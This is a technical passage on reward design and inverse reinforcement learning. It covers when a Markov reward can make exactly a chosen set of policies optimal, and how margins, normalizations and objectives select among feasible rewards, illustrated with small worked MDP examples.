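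We still need to show that every acceptable policy beats any unacceptable policy. Improving steps from an unacceptable policy end at a policy that is optimal from every state, so they must eventually enter the acceptable set. The last policy before they enter belongs to the fringe, and its start-state value is no lower than the original policy's. Every acceptable policy beats this fringe policy and therefore beats the original one. The argument requires only that improving steps never lower the start-state value, so it still holds when a step leaves the value at s0 unchanged.

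A realizable set must be connected, but connectedness is not sufficient. A counterexample extends the alternating environment to three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle. The acceptable policies are π111, π112, π122 and π222. Each differs from the next in one state, so the set is connected. But π111 and π222 together use both actions in every state, as do the unacceptable policies π121 and π212. The visits of the two pairs therefore have the same sum, so no reward can make both π111 and π222 better than both π121 and π212. The linear program detects that the set is not realizable, which a check for connectedness would miss.

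### States that a policy never reaches

π11 and π12 have identical visits in the stay-or-switch environment, so no reward can single out π11 by start-state value. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which the designer accepts one policy but rejects another that differs from it only in an unreachable state.

With two or more actions, a reward can single out one policy from s0 exactly when that policy reaches every state. If it never reaches some state, changing its action there gives a second policy with the same visits, and so the same expected return under any reward. If it reaches every state, we can use the reward from the previous section, which is 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others. Any other deterministic policy behaves identically until it first takes a different action. Since the original policy reaches a state where the two differ, the other policy has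 a positive chance of taking a different action there or earlier, so its expected return is negative, while the original's is 0.

When policies are judged from a single start state, a designer who wants a policy that never visits some states must therefore also accept every policy that differs from it only in those states. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy that visits only 3 states has 4⁷ = 16,384 such variants, including itself, and the designer must list them all. If the agent can start in any state, every policy reaches every state, so this problem does not arise.

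### The allowed-actions test

The reward of 0 and −1 can also single out many sets of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a set contains exactly the optimal policies for some reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a non-empty set of allowed actions in each state. Their result includes policies that randomize among the allowed actions.

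A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly the policies that take only allowed actions optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so the allowed actions in a state are those with the highest value. A reward therefore can't make the choice in one state depend on the choice in another, as the XOR set requires.

Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy by its expected value from the start state, but their proof treats each state separately and does not account for states that a policy never reaches. It therefore proves the result for policies that are optimal from every state. The value-difference identity gives a modified test for optimality from s0. The derivation below is not in their paper.

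For each state s, let o(s) be the set of actions taken in s by the acceptable policies that reach s from s0. Under the modified test, a set of deterministic policies has an equal realization exactly when it includes every deterministic policy that takes an action from o(s) in each state s it reaches.

To see that this condition is necessary, suppose that some reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal from s0, and let π* be a policy that is optimal from every state. None of its advantages is positive. For any policy π, the identity gives

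V^π(s0) − V^π*(s0) = Σ ρ^π(s,a) A^π*(s,a).

The left side is zero only if every action that π takes in a state it reaches has zero advantage. All the actions in o(s) therefore have zero advantage. A policy that takes only these actions in the states it reaches is then optimal from s0, so the set must include it.

The condition is sufficient because we can give a reward of 0 to the actions in o(s) and −1 to all others. Every acceptable policy then has value 0 from s0, and no policy can do better. An unacceptable policy must take some action outside o(s) in a state it reaches, so its value is negative.

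The fringe proof makes the test practical by reducing it to checking whether each fringe policy takes an action outside o(s) in some state it reaches. If they all do, the reward of 0 and −1 gives an equal realization, and otherwise no reward does. The result depends only on which transitions have positive probability. Their exact probabilities do not affect it, and neither does the discount factor, as long as it is above 0.

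The set {π11, π12, π21} shows the difference between the two versions of the test. Each state has two actions that appear somewhere in the set, so Skalse and Abate's condition would require all four policies. In the alternating environment, where every policy reaches both states, the modified test also requires all four. In the stay-or-switch environment, π21 is the only acceptable policy that reaches s1, and it stays there, so o(s1) contains only staying. A reward of −1 for switching in s1 and 0 for everything else gives the three acceptable policies a value of 0 and π22 a value of −4.737.

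| Acceptable set | Alternating, equal | Alternating, range | Stay-or-switch, equal and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| {π11} | yes | yes | no |
| {π21} | yes | yes | yes |
| {π11, π12} | yes | yes | yes |
| {π12, π21} | no | no | no |
| {π11, π12, π21} | no | yes | yes |

Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies, 9 have an equal realization in the alternating environment and 13 have a range realization. In the stay-or-switch environment, 7 sets have an equal realization, and the same 7 have a range realization. Each of these sets includes either both π11 and π12 or neither.

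Equal realization with state-action rewards therefore does not require a linear program. A linear program is still useful when acceptable policies may differ in value, the designer wants to order policies, the form of the reward is restricted, or one reward must work in several environments.

### State-only rewards

A state-only reward cannot use the 0/−1 construction and can influence the choice of an action only through the states that the action leads to. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, characterizes the sets of deterministic policies that are exactly the ones optimal from every state under some state-only reward.

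The characterization uses a number u(s) for each state, which we can think of as a score. A set passes if it consists of all the policies that, in each state, choose an action with the highest expected score of the next state. For an action a in the allowed set and an action b outside it, the requirement is

Σ P(s'|s,a) u(s') > Σ P(s'|s,b) u(s'), summed over next states s',

and any two allowed actions in the same state must tie. These conditions are linear in u and do not involve γ. Once a small margin replaces the strict inequality, a linear program with one score per state and one margin can test them.

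Given suitable scores, the reward is

R(s) = u(s) − γ max_a Σ P(s'|s,a) u(s').

Moving the last term to the other side shows that u(s) equals the reward in s plus γ times the best expected score of the next state. This is the equation for the optimal values, which has only one solution, so u(s) is the optimal value of s. The optimal actions are therefore those that give the highest expected u in the next state. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same comparison of expected next-state values for a single policy, but writes the values in terms of R, so γ appears in the inequalities.

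For π21 in the stay-or-switch environment, the condition at both states is u(s1) > u(s0). With u(s0) = 0 and u(s1) = 1, the formula gives R(s0) = −0.9 and R(s1) = 0.1 when γ = 0.9, and R(s0) = −0.5 and R(s1) = 0.5 when γ = 0.5. Both rewards make π21 the only optimal policy, with optimal values of 0 at s0 and 1 at s1.

This is an instance of a more general construction in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). If a state-only reward makes a set of policies optimal at one discount factor, its optimal values can serve as the scores u in the formula with a different discount factor. The resulting reward makes the same set optimal and preserves the optimal values. So a designer needs a different reward when γ changes, but state-only rewards can still single out the same sets of policies.

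Turner also states the result for the limits as γ approaches 0 and 1, where it can fail. Suppose that state s offers a choice between x and y, which lead to x' and y' respectively, and that x' and y' lead to the same final state. Another state t offers a choice between x' and y'. The designer accepts either choice in s but only x' in t. Suitable scores exist, with u(x) = u(y) and u(x') > u(y'). But the choice in t requires R(x') > R(y'), and a tie in s requires R(x) − R(y) = γ(R(y') − R(x')). Since R(x') and R(y') differ, a fixed reward can satisfy this equation at only one value of γ. In the limit, the same reward would have to work for every γ sufficiently close to 0 or to 1.

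The policy "stay everywhere" fails the test, as it failed Ng and Russell's, because its two choices require opposite rankings of the states. Turner describes such a set as implying incoherent preferences over next states. He proves that every optimal policy set is coherent, meaning that some scores are consistent with all its choices. He conjectures a converse, that if the choices are coherent for certain scores, every policy in the set maximizes the expected next score. The conjecture follows directly from his definition, which requires the actions chosen in a state to score at least as high as every alternative there.

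As well as having coherent scores, the set must be complete, meaning that it contains every combination of its allowed actions. Turner derives from this that the number of actions the set uses in any one state must divide the number of policies in the set. The three-policy set above uses two actions in each state, and two does not divide three, so it cannot be the set of policies that are optimal from every state.

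If the designer cares only about the value from s0, the conditions on u apply only in states that some acceptable policy reaches, and o(s) is the set of allowed actions in each of those states. The set of policies must also pass the modified allowed-actions test. Turner does not treat this case, but the result follows from the same argument about zero advantages.

### Convex hulls and rewards with several dimensions

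Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, describes range realization using two convex hulls, one for the discounted visits of the acceptable policies and one for those of the unacceptable policies. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. A reward and a threshold c that give every acceptable policy a value of at least c and every unacceptable policy a value below c exist exactly when the two hulls have no point in common.

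If the hulls share a point, some weighted average of the acceptable policies' visits equals some weighted average of the unacceptable policies' visits. The two averages have the same value under any reward, so no reward can give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. If the hulls do not meet, a flat boundary separates them, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the reward.

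For the XOR set, the shared point is the average of ρ12 and ρ21, which is also the average of ρ11 and ρ22. The weights, each one half, are a certificate of infeasibility.

Miura lets the designer leave some policies in neither group and put randomized policies in either. This is more flexible than treating every unlisted policy as unacceptable, but the fringe shortcut no longer applies. The designer may have no opinion about a neighbour of an acceptable policy, and requiring acceptable policies to beat that neighbour could exclude a reward that would otherwise work.

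When one reward is not enough, Miura uses a reward with several dimensions and sets a lower limit on the value in each. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, rather than if it maximizes value. For the XOR set, two dimensions are enough. Action a1 gives a reward of (0, 0), a2 gives (1, −1), and the lower limits are (2, −8), so the discounted number of times the agent takes a2 must lie between 2 and 8. This number is 4.737 for π12 and 5.263 for π21, which are feasible, and 0 for π11 and 10 for π22, which are not.

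In general, a reward with several dimensions can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's visits lie in the convex hull of the acceptable policies' visits. It needs at most one dimension per unacceptable policy. For deterministic policies, the condition holds whenever no acceptable policy has the same visits as an unacceptable one, because a deterministic policy's visits are a corner of the polytope and cannot be an average of other points in it.

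A direct construction uses one dimension for each unacceptable policy b and gives a reward of 1 in that dimension whenever the agent takes an action b would not take. Policy b gets 0, and every acceptable policy whose visits differ from b's gets a positive amount, so a small enough positive minimum excludes only b and policies close to it. This may use far more dimensions than necessary, because one dimension can often exclude several policies.

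The constraints separate the listed policies but do not necessarily enforce the behaviour the list was meant to capture. In the XOR example, an agent that chooses between a1 and a2 with equal probability at every step has an expected discounted count of 5 for a2. It meets both limits even though it does not use each action in exactly one state. Any set defined by linear constraints contains every weighted average of its members, so an agent that can randomize has options that the designer may not have considered.

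### Orderings of policies and trajectories

Designers can also rank unacceptable policies against each other. Abel and colleagues let the designer give a partial ordering of deterministic policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. Each statement that π is better than π' becomes the constraint (ρ^π − ρ^π') · R ≥ ε, and each tie becomes an equation. The program contains every listed comparison and needs no fringe.

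In the alternating environment, the equation V12 + V21 = V11 + V22 permits only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies. The best and worst policies must choose different actions in both states. For example, the reward of 1 for a1 produces the ranking π11 > π12 > π21 > π22. The ranking π11 > π22 > π12 > π21 is impossible because V11 + V22 would exceed V12 + V21.

Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task by a ranking of policies rather than a set of optimal ones. A learning agent in a complex environment may never find an optimal policy, so the reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly. They study rankings that combine a policy's values under several rewards, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking of all policies only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. For instance, no single Markov reward can rank policies by the lowest of their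 values unless one of the original rewards gives every policy its lowest value.

Abel and colleagues also consider orderings of trajectories, which are sequences of N states and actions. The return of a trajectory is R(s_0,a_0) + γR(s_1,a_1) + … + γ^(N−1)R(s_{N−1},a_{N−1}), where subscripts mark time, so comparisons between trajectories are again linear in R. As printed in their appendix, the constraint for a pair of trajectories requires the difference in returns to be at most ε. Because ε is maximized, any reward satisfies this constraint. It should instead require the better trajectory's return to exceed the other's by at least ε.

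No reward can express the XOR preference over trajectories either. In the alternating environment, this preference favors two-step trajectories that use a different action in each step. The two preferred trajectories together contain the same rewards, with the same discounts, as the other two, so they cannot both have higher returns than the others. These returns do not depend on the transition probabilities, so neither does the failure. For the same reason, a reward that orders a list of trajectories correctly does so in every environment with the same discount factor.

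### One reward for several environments

When a designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, but the candidates share their states and actions, Abel and colleagues combine the constraints from each environment into one linear program. The constraints all use the same rewards, but the visits in them depend on the environment. A solution is a reward that realizes the set of policies in every environment. If the program has no solution, no such reward exists.

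Each environment may have a suitable reward even when no single reward works in all of them. Abel and colleagues give an example with two environments, both with states s0, s1 and s2. From s0, the agent moves to s1 or s2 with equal probability. In the first environment, a1 then keeps the agent in its current state and a2 moves it between s1 and s2. In the second environment, the two actions swap effects. The acceptable policies take a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, with either action in s0.

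In the first environment, these policies take the agent to s1 and keep it there, so a reward of 1 in s1 and −1 in s2 realizes the set. In the second environment, they take the agent to s2, so the rewards must be reversed. No state-only reward can realize the set in both environments.

Abel and colleagues prove the result only for state-only rewards and suspect that similar cases exist for richer ones. In their own example, a state-action reward of −1 for a2 in s1, −1 for a1 in s2 and 0 otherwise works in both environments, so the example does not extend to state-action rewards. If every policy reaches every state in each environment, the allowed actions are the same in all of them. A single reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest then gives an equal realization in every environment, provided that the set of policies has one at all.

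But for range realization, the suspicion about state-action rewards is correct. Consider an example with three states and three environments. In environment i, the agent is in state i with probability 1/2 and in each of the other two states with probability 1/4 at every step, including the first, whatever it does. The acceptable policies are those that take a1 in at least two of the three states. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the reward for a1 minus the reward for a2 in states 1, 2 and 3.

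In the first environment, the policy that takes a1 only in states 2 and 3 must have a higher value than the policy that takes a1 only in state 1. This requires d2/4 + d3/4 > d1/2, or d2 + d3 > 2d1. The other environments require d1 + d3 > 2d2 and d1 + d2 > 2d3. Adding the three inequalities gives 2(d1 + d2 + d3) > 2(d1 + d2 + d3), which is impossible. Yet each environment alone has a suitable reward, which is 1 for a1 in the most frequent state, 2 for a1 in the other states, and 0 for a2. A policy's value then rises by the same amount for each state in which it takes a1.

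A reward that also depends on the next state can work in all three environments. Suppose a1 gives a reward of 3 if the agent moves to a different state and −1 if it stays in the same state, while a2 again gives 0. The expected reward for a1 is then 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 in the most frequent state and 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2 in the other two, as required in each environment. Letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing in a single environment, but across several environments the same next-state reward can act as a different state-action reward in each.

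*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) determines when two environments have the same optimal actions in every state under every reward of a given form. If a reward of that form makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal from every state in one such environment, it also does so in the other. For state-only rewards, two environments have this property exactly when every deterministic policy has the same feasible reward set in both. In one of the paper's examples, which has two states and two actions, action b is more likely than action a to lead to the second state, from either state and in both environments. Under any state-only reward, b is optimal in both states if the second state has the higher reward, and a is optimal in both if it has the lower reward. The exact transition probabilities can therefore differ between the environments without changing any optimal action.

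State-action rewards are more sensitive to the environment. Batra proves that two environments agree under all state-action rewards exactly when every deterministic policy has the same advantages in both, for every reward. Many different environments can still agree. With 10 states, 4 actions and only positive transition probabilities, the environments near a given one form a 360-dimensional space, and those that agree with it form a 90-dimensional part of that space. When rewards depend on the next state and every state has at least two actions, no other environment agrees with the given one.

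## Analysis of objectives: zero rewards, normalization and margins

Many rewards can make the same policies optimal, and the one a linear program returns depends on its objective and its limits on the rewards. Without an objective or a margin, the program may return a reward of zero everywhere, which satisfies the optimality inequalities of any policy.

### Rewards under which every policy ties

The zero reward turns every inequality (ρ^π − ρ^π') · R ≥ 0 into 0 ≥ 0. It is degenerate because it gives all policies the same value.

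Excluding the zero reward is not enough, because constant rewards and all other potential shapings of zero also make every policy tie. They have the following form, with any number v(s) for each state:

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), summed over next states s'.

This is the explicit form with every slack equal to zero, which makes every advantage zero. Conversely, if all policies have the same value from every state, all advantages are zero and the reward must have this form.

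A degenerate reward can look informative because it differs between actions. In the stay-or-switch environment with γ = 0.9, choosing v(s0) = 0 and v(s1) = 10 gives a reward of 0 for staying in s0, −9 for leaving s0, 1 for staying in s1 and 10 for leaving s1. The policy π21 receives −9 for moving to s1 and then 1 per step, and those later rewards have a total discounted value of 9. The policy π22 alternates between −9 and 10, and each 10 arrives one step after a −9, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. The other two policies stay in s0 and receive 0, so all four policies have a start-state value of 0.

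Kim and colleagues exclude the zero reward by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. They point out that the constant reward still satisfies their constraints. Other degenerate rewards satisfy them too. Adding 9 to each reward in the example and dividing by 38 gives 9/38, 0, 10/38 and 19/38, which sum to 1 and still make every policy tie.

Fixing the sum of R, its largest entry or some other measure of its size does not exclude degenerate rewards, because they come in every size. Degenerate rewards make every difference between policies, and every advantage, equal to zero, so a remedy must require some of these differences to be positive. For example, since the advantage is −ζ, we could fix the sum of the penalties ζ(s,a) at 1 instead of the sum of the rewards. This excludes every reward under which all policies tie from every state, but the whole penalty can still fall on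 one action and leave ties elsewhere. For the policy to be the only one that is optimal from every state, each unused action must have a positive penalty.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the zero reward but overlook constant rewards. They write each inequality in Ng and Russell's theorem as F · R ≥ 0, with one vector F for each state and alternative action. If the origin lies outside the convex hull of these vectors, some reward makes the policy strictly best. If it lies on the boundary, the policy can be optimal but not strictly best. If it lies in the interior, they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal.

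The interior case cannot occur, because the rows of every transition matrix sum to 1 and the entries of each F therefore sum to 0. Any constant reward then gives F · R = 0. For "stay everywhere" in the stay-or-switch environment, the vectors are (10, −10) and (−10, 10), and the origin is halfway between them.

### Unbounded margins

A positive margin excludes the degenerate rewards, but it scales with the reward. If the rewards are unbounded, the largest margin is therefore either zero or infinite.

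Algorithm 1, as Abel and colleagues print it, therefore has no optimal reward to return for any realizable set. One simple repair is to keep each reward between −1 and 1 and maximize ε. Another is to fix ε at 1 and minimize the largest absolute reward. Both give the same rewards up to scale. If the first program reaches a margin of m, the largest absolute reward in the second is 1/m.

Fixing both the margin and the bound on rewards can leave the program with no solution. In the alternating environment, many rewards make π11 the best policy, but no reward between −1 and 1 lets it beat every other policy by a margin of 10. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem in their program for policy orderings by fixing the increment between policies and leaving the rewards unbounded.

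The rewards must also be bounded both above and below. The constraint R(s) ≤ Rmax, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add to keep the objective finite, is not enough on its own because the rewards of states that the policy avoids can still fall without limit.

Even with a proper bound, the best reward may not be unique. For π11 in the alternating environment, let d0 and d1 be the reward for a1 minus the reward for a2 in s0 and s1. Then π11 beats π21 by 5.263 d0 and π12 by 4.737 d1. With rewards between −1 and 1, neither difference can exceed 2, so the largest margin is 4.737 × 2 = 9.474. Reaching it requires d1 = 2, but any d0 from 1.8 to 2 is large enough. The rewards for a1 and a2 in s0 can therefore be 1 and −1, 0.8 and −1, 0.9 and −0.9, or any of infinitely many other pairs, depending on the solver.

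### Summed gaps, the L1 penalty and strict separability

For a state-only reward, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes an objective with two parts. The first adds up, over all states, the gap between the policy's action and the second-best action. The second subtracts a penalty on large rewards. As Komanduru and Honorio restate it, the program for a policy that takes a1 everywhere is

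maximize Σ_s min_a F_{s,a} · R − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

subject to F_{s,a} · R ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax, where a ranges over the actions other than a1. Each F_{s,a} · R is an action gap divided by γ. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a few extra variables turn the problem into a linear program. One variable per state, no larger than any of that state's gaps, replaces the minimum, and another, at least as large as both R(s) and −R(s), replaces the absolute value.

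For the policy "go to s1 and stay" in the stay-or-switch environment, the gap in both states is R(s1) − R(s0). The objective is therefore

2(R(s1) − R(s0)) − λ(|R(s0)| + |R(s1)|).

With rewards between −1 and 1, the solution for any λ below 2 is R(s0) = −1 and R(s1) = 1, with an objective of 4 − 2λ. For λ above 2, the solution is zero in both states, so the reward jumps from ±1 to zero at λ = 2 instead of shrinking gradually as the penalty grows. At exactly 2, every reward with R(s0) ≤ 0 ≤ R(s1) is optimal, with an objective of 0.

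A threshold exists in every environment because doubling R doubles both parts of the objective. If any reward makes the objective positive, scaling that reward up increases the objective further, until one of its values reaches Rmax. If none does, the zero reward is optimal. The threshold is the largest possible ratio of the summed gap to the sum of absolute rewards.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty encourages rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. The two-state example is too small to show this. Consider instead an environment with three junctions and three final states x, y and z. An agent that enters a final state stays there forever and has no more choices, so the state is worth 10 times its reward. At the first two junctions the policy goes to x instead of y, and at the third it goes to y instead of z. The summed gap is

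20(R(x) − R(y)) + 10(R(y) − R(z)) = 20R(x) − 10R(y) − 10R(z).

| Penalty | R(x) | R(y) | R(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 10 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| λ between 10 and 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| λ above 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the penalty makes the reward sparser before it removes the reward. But y and z have the same reward in every row, so at the third junction the policy's choice ties with the alternative. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would make all three choices strictly better. The sum increases faster when the first two gaps grow than when the third does, so the program's solution leaves the third at zero. Below the threshold, the rule excludes rewards under which all policies tie, but it does not guarantee a positive gap in each state.

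Komanduru and Honorio's program requires F · R ≥ 1 for every state and alternative action, and minimizes the sum of absolute rewards. In the junction example, the only solution is rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which make all three choices strictly better than the alternatives.

The program has a solution only if some state-only reward makes the policy strictly best in every state. Komanduru and Honorio call this assumption β-strict separability, where β is a gap that a reward whose absolute values sum to 1 can guarantee in every state. The largest such β is 1 divided by the program's optimal value, which gives 1/0.2 = 5 in the junction example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) uses the same relationship to measure the separability of randomly generated problems.

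The assumption fails for "stay everywhere", whose two gaps have opposite signs, and for every policy in the alternating environment, where each F is zero. Even when the assumption holds, the solution may not be unique. For "go to s1 and stay", any reward with R(s0) ≤ 0 ≤ R(s1) and R(s1) − R(s0) = 1 is optimal. These rewards range from R(s0) = −1 and R(s1) = 0 to R(s0) = 0 and R(s1) = 1.

### Margins on start-state values and on action values

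Algorithm 1 measures its margin ε in start-state value. To see what this implies for a single action, let π' be a policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise agrees with π. In the value-difference identity, only this one action has a nonzero advantage, so

V^π(s0) − V^π'(s0) = ρ^π'(s,a) × (−A^π(s,a)).

The value lost by a one-state deviation is the loss each time the agent takes the deviating action, multiplied by the deviating policy's discounted visits to that state. These can differ greatly from the visits under π. In the stay-or-switch environment, the agent leaves s0 immediately under π21. If it stays instead, it faces the same choice at every step and makes 10 discounted visits to s0.

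A start-state margin therefore gives little information about rarely visited states. Suppose that, as in the alternating environment, actions affect only the immediate reward, and that one state receives 0.01 discounted visits while another receives 5. With rewards between −1 and 1, the worst mistake in the rare state lowers the reward by 2 per visit but the start-state value by 0.02. An agent whose start-state value is within 0.02 of the optimum may still make that mistake.

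The rare state also weakens the margin elsewhere. Since ε cannot exceed 0.02, a wrong action in the frequently visited state needs to lose only 0.004 per visit to satisfy the program, and a larger loss there does not improve the objective.

Alternatively, the margin can apply to action values, so that the policy's action in every state must be better than each other action by at least δ. This excludes every reward that produces a tie for the best action in any state, and it treats rarely and frequently visited states alike. It also requires us to know the policy's action in every state, including states the policy never reaches from s0.

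The two margins can select different rewards for the same policy. For π21 in the stay-or-switch environment, with state-action rewards between −1 and 1, they differ in one entry:

| | Largest start-state margin | Largest action-value margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in s0 | −1 | −1 |
| Switch in s0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in s1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch in s1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lead over the next-best policy | 18 | 9.474 |
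| Smallest action gap | 1.8 | 2 |

Under the first reward, each stay in s0 loses 1.8 in value and each switch in s1 loses 3.8. Multiplying each loss by the deviating policy's visits to that state gives 10 × 1.8 = 18 and 4.737 × 3.8 = 18. Maximizing the start-state margin equalizes these products, whereas maximizing the action-value margin equalizes the losses per action, which are both 2 under the second reward.

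### Margins that grow with distance

A fixed start-state margin is the same for every alternative policy, whether it departs from the demonstrated behaviour once or at every step. In maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, the required margin grows with the alternative policy's distance from the demonstrated behaviour.

One way to measure the distance of π' is δ times its discounted visits to state-action pairs that the demonstrated policy π never visits. Let ℓ(s,a) be δ for those pairs and 0 for all others. The requirement is then

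ρ^π · R ≥ ρ^π' · R + ρ^π' · ℓ for every policy π'.

Since ρ^π · ℓ = 0, we can add it to the left side. The condition now states that π is optimal under the reward R + ℓ. In other words, π must remain optimal after every action it does not take receives a bonus of δ. The dual form can therefore replace the comparisons with all other policies by one inequality per state and action:

v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + ℓ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), with v(s0) = ρ^π · R.

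Kim and colleagues use this constraint in an appendix as a margin on the slack of the Bellman inequalities. They prove that any policy then loses at least δ times its visits to the undemonstrated pairs. A state with 0.01 visits has to contribute only 0.01δ to the start-state difference, so it no longer limits the margin for the other states.

Ratliff and colleagues penalize demonstrations that violate the margin instead of forbidding violations. They also penalize the squared norm of the reward weights, which makes their program quadratic instead of linear. Kim and colleagues also allow for imperfect demonstrators, but they apply the slack margin only to pairs that no demonstrator visits, and the guaranteed loss falls by the smallest of the demonstrators' permitted shortfalls (with values and visits scaled by 1−γ).

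Both approaches assume that undemonstrated behaviour is worse. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator always takes the first, the margin penalizes the second anyway. The normalization also limits how large δ can be. When the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, no reward gives π21 in the stay-or-switch environment a slack above 0.9 on both of its unused actions, so the program is infeasible if δ exceeds 0.9.

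### Contrast with a baseline policy

When a policy clearly worse than the demonstrators is available, it can serve as a baseline in the objective. Kim and colleagues select a reward from the feasible set by maximizing the demonstrators' average return minus the baseline's return. They suggest using the pretrained model as the baseline when fine-tuning a language model, and the uniformly random policy when no better baseline is available.

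The objective excludes rewards that give the demonstrators and the baseline the same return, provided that some feasible reward separates them. It does not separate the demonstrators from any other policy. Suppose that the only demonstrator follows π11 in the alternating environment and the baseline chooses both actions with equal probability. The difference in their start-state values is

2.632 d0 + 2.368 d1.

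Under Kim and colleagues' normalization the rewards sum to 1, so the best solution puts the whole reward on the action with the larger coefficient, a1 in s0. The policy π12 also takes a1 in s0, so it ties with π11. Splitting the reward between a1 in s0 and a1 in s1 would make π11 uniquely optimal but reduce the contrast with the baseline. Combining the baseline objective with a margin on the slack prevents such ties.

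### Central points of the feasible set

Another approach is to choose a reward well inside the feasible set, away from the boundaries where other policies become optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that a reward in the relative interior of the set (its interior within the smallest flat space containing it) has no avoidable ties. If the target policy is deterministic, every other optimal policy has the same discounted visits as the target.

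In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. They want a policy for a new environment, where different feasible rewards may have different optimal policies. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the smallest average shortfall from the optimal value across the rewards being averaged.

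The average depends on how we bound the set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 for a Bayesian method, can favor some policies over others. State-only rewards in the stay-or-switch environment are an extreme case. The policy π21 is optimal when R(s1) exceeds R(s0), and π12 is optimal when R(s0) exceeds R(s1), each with probability one half. The policies π11 and π22 are optimal only when the two rewards are equal, which has probability zero.

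To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli bound the optimal values and the advantages instead of the rewards. For a policy that reaches every state, the values V(s) in the explicit form range over an interval centred on zero, and the penalties ζ(s,a) for unused actions range from 0 to a constant C. Converting from V and ζ to R changes volumes by a factor that depends on the policy, so they adjust the bound on V for each policy to cancel this factor and give every deterministic policy the same volume of rewards.

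The values average to 0 and the penalties to C/2, so the average reward is 0 for the policy's own actions and −C/2 for all others. Rescaling gives Lazzati and Metelli's result, a reward of 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action. In states that the policy never visits, it could have chosen any of the k actions, so each receives the average, 1/k.

This is the 0/−1 reward, shifted and rescaled, and it has the same weakness when the actions' effects change. The centre depends on the class of rewards. For π21 with state-only rewards between −1 and 1, the feasible set is a triangle whose centroid is R(s0) = −1/3 and R(s1) = 1/3. This reward still leads the agent to s1 if the two actions swap effects.

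Lazzati and Metelli use their distribution as a mathematical tool for choosing a compromise, and do not assume that the expert's true reward follows it. They also show that the equal volumes may not carry over to another environment.

### Margins under two discount factors

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) choose among feasible rewards to make learning easier. Common learning algorithms converge faster with a smaller discount factor, because the agent doesn't need to look as far ahead. The environment fixes γ, so they look for rewards under which the target policy is also optimal at a smaller discount factor. They define the subjective discount of a reward as the smallest γ' such that the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ' to γ.

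Their linear program takes the target policy, the environment and a candidate γ' as inputs. The unknowns are δ and a reward for each feature of the states (a feature could mark the goal, for example), with the reward of a state equal to the weighted sum of its features. The program does the following:

- It computes the discounted features that the agent collects from each state under the target policy, once with γ and once with γ'. It does the same for an agent that first takes some other action and then follows the policy.
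- Using these totals, it requires the target action in every state to beat each other action by at least δ under γ, and again under γ'.
- It keeps each feature's reward between −1 and 1 and maximizes δ.

Solving the program for different values of γ' shows how short the lookahead can be. The margin δ may approach zero as γ' decreases, so Sowerby and colleagues also require δ ≥ 0.01.

Requiring a minimum action gap δ excludes some rewards that make the target policy optimal. In a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal has a smallest action gap of about 0.0024 because the goal is so far from the first state. This reward therefore has no subjective discount under the threshold δ. A penalty of 1 per step has a smallest gap of about 0.0485. Combining the two gives a smallest gap of 0.0509, the sum of the separate gaps, as expected because values are linear in the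 reward.

The program checks only the two discount factors γ and γ', although the definition of the subjective discount covers every value between them. An action can be optimal at both and not in between. Suppose that the target action leads to rewards of 0.24, −1 and 1 in three successive steps, and the alternative leads to none. With a discount factor of d, the target action's rewards are worth 0.24 − d + d² when the first is undiscounted. This is 0.15 at both 0.1 and 0.9 but −0.01 at 0.5. A reward function that satisfies both sets of constraints can therefore have a larger subjective discount than the γ' in the program. The same problem can affect Sowerby and colleagues' separate binary search for the subjective discount, since optimality can disappear and return as the discount factor falls.

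### Whether to select one reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a margin is a convention, not evidence about the true reward. The demonstrated policy is optimal under every reward in the feasible set, so if we assume only that the expert is optimal, observing more of the same behaviour in the same environment cannot favor a reward with a larger margin. The true reward may have a small margin, since an expert may be nearly indifferent between the action it takes and another one.

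The convention can still determine what an agent does when its actions have different effects, even if no demonstration supports one behaviour over another. The two rewards in the table for π21 make the same policy optimal and have the same bounds. If the actions swap effects, the reward with the largest start-state margin makes it optimal to alternate between s0 and s1, while the one with the largest action-value margin makes it optimal to stay in s0 forever.

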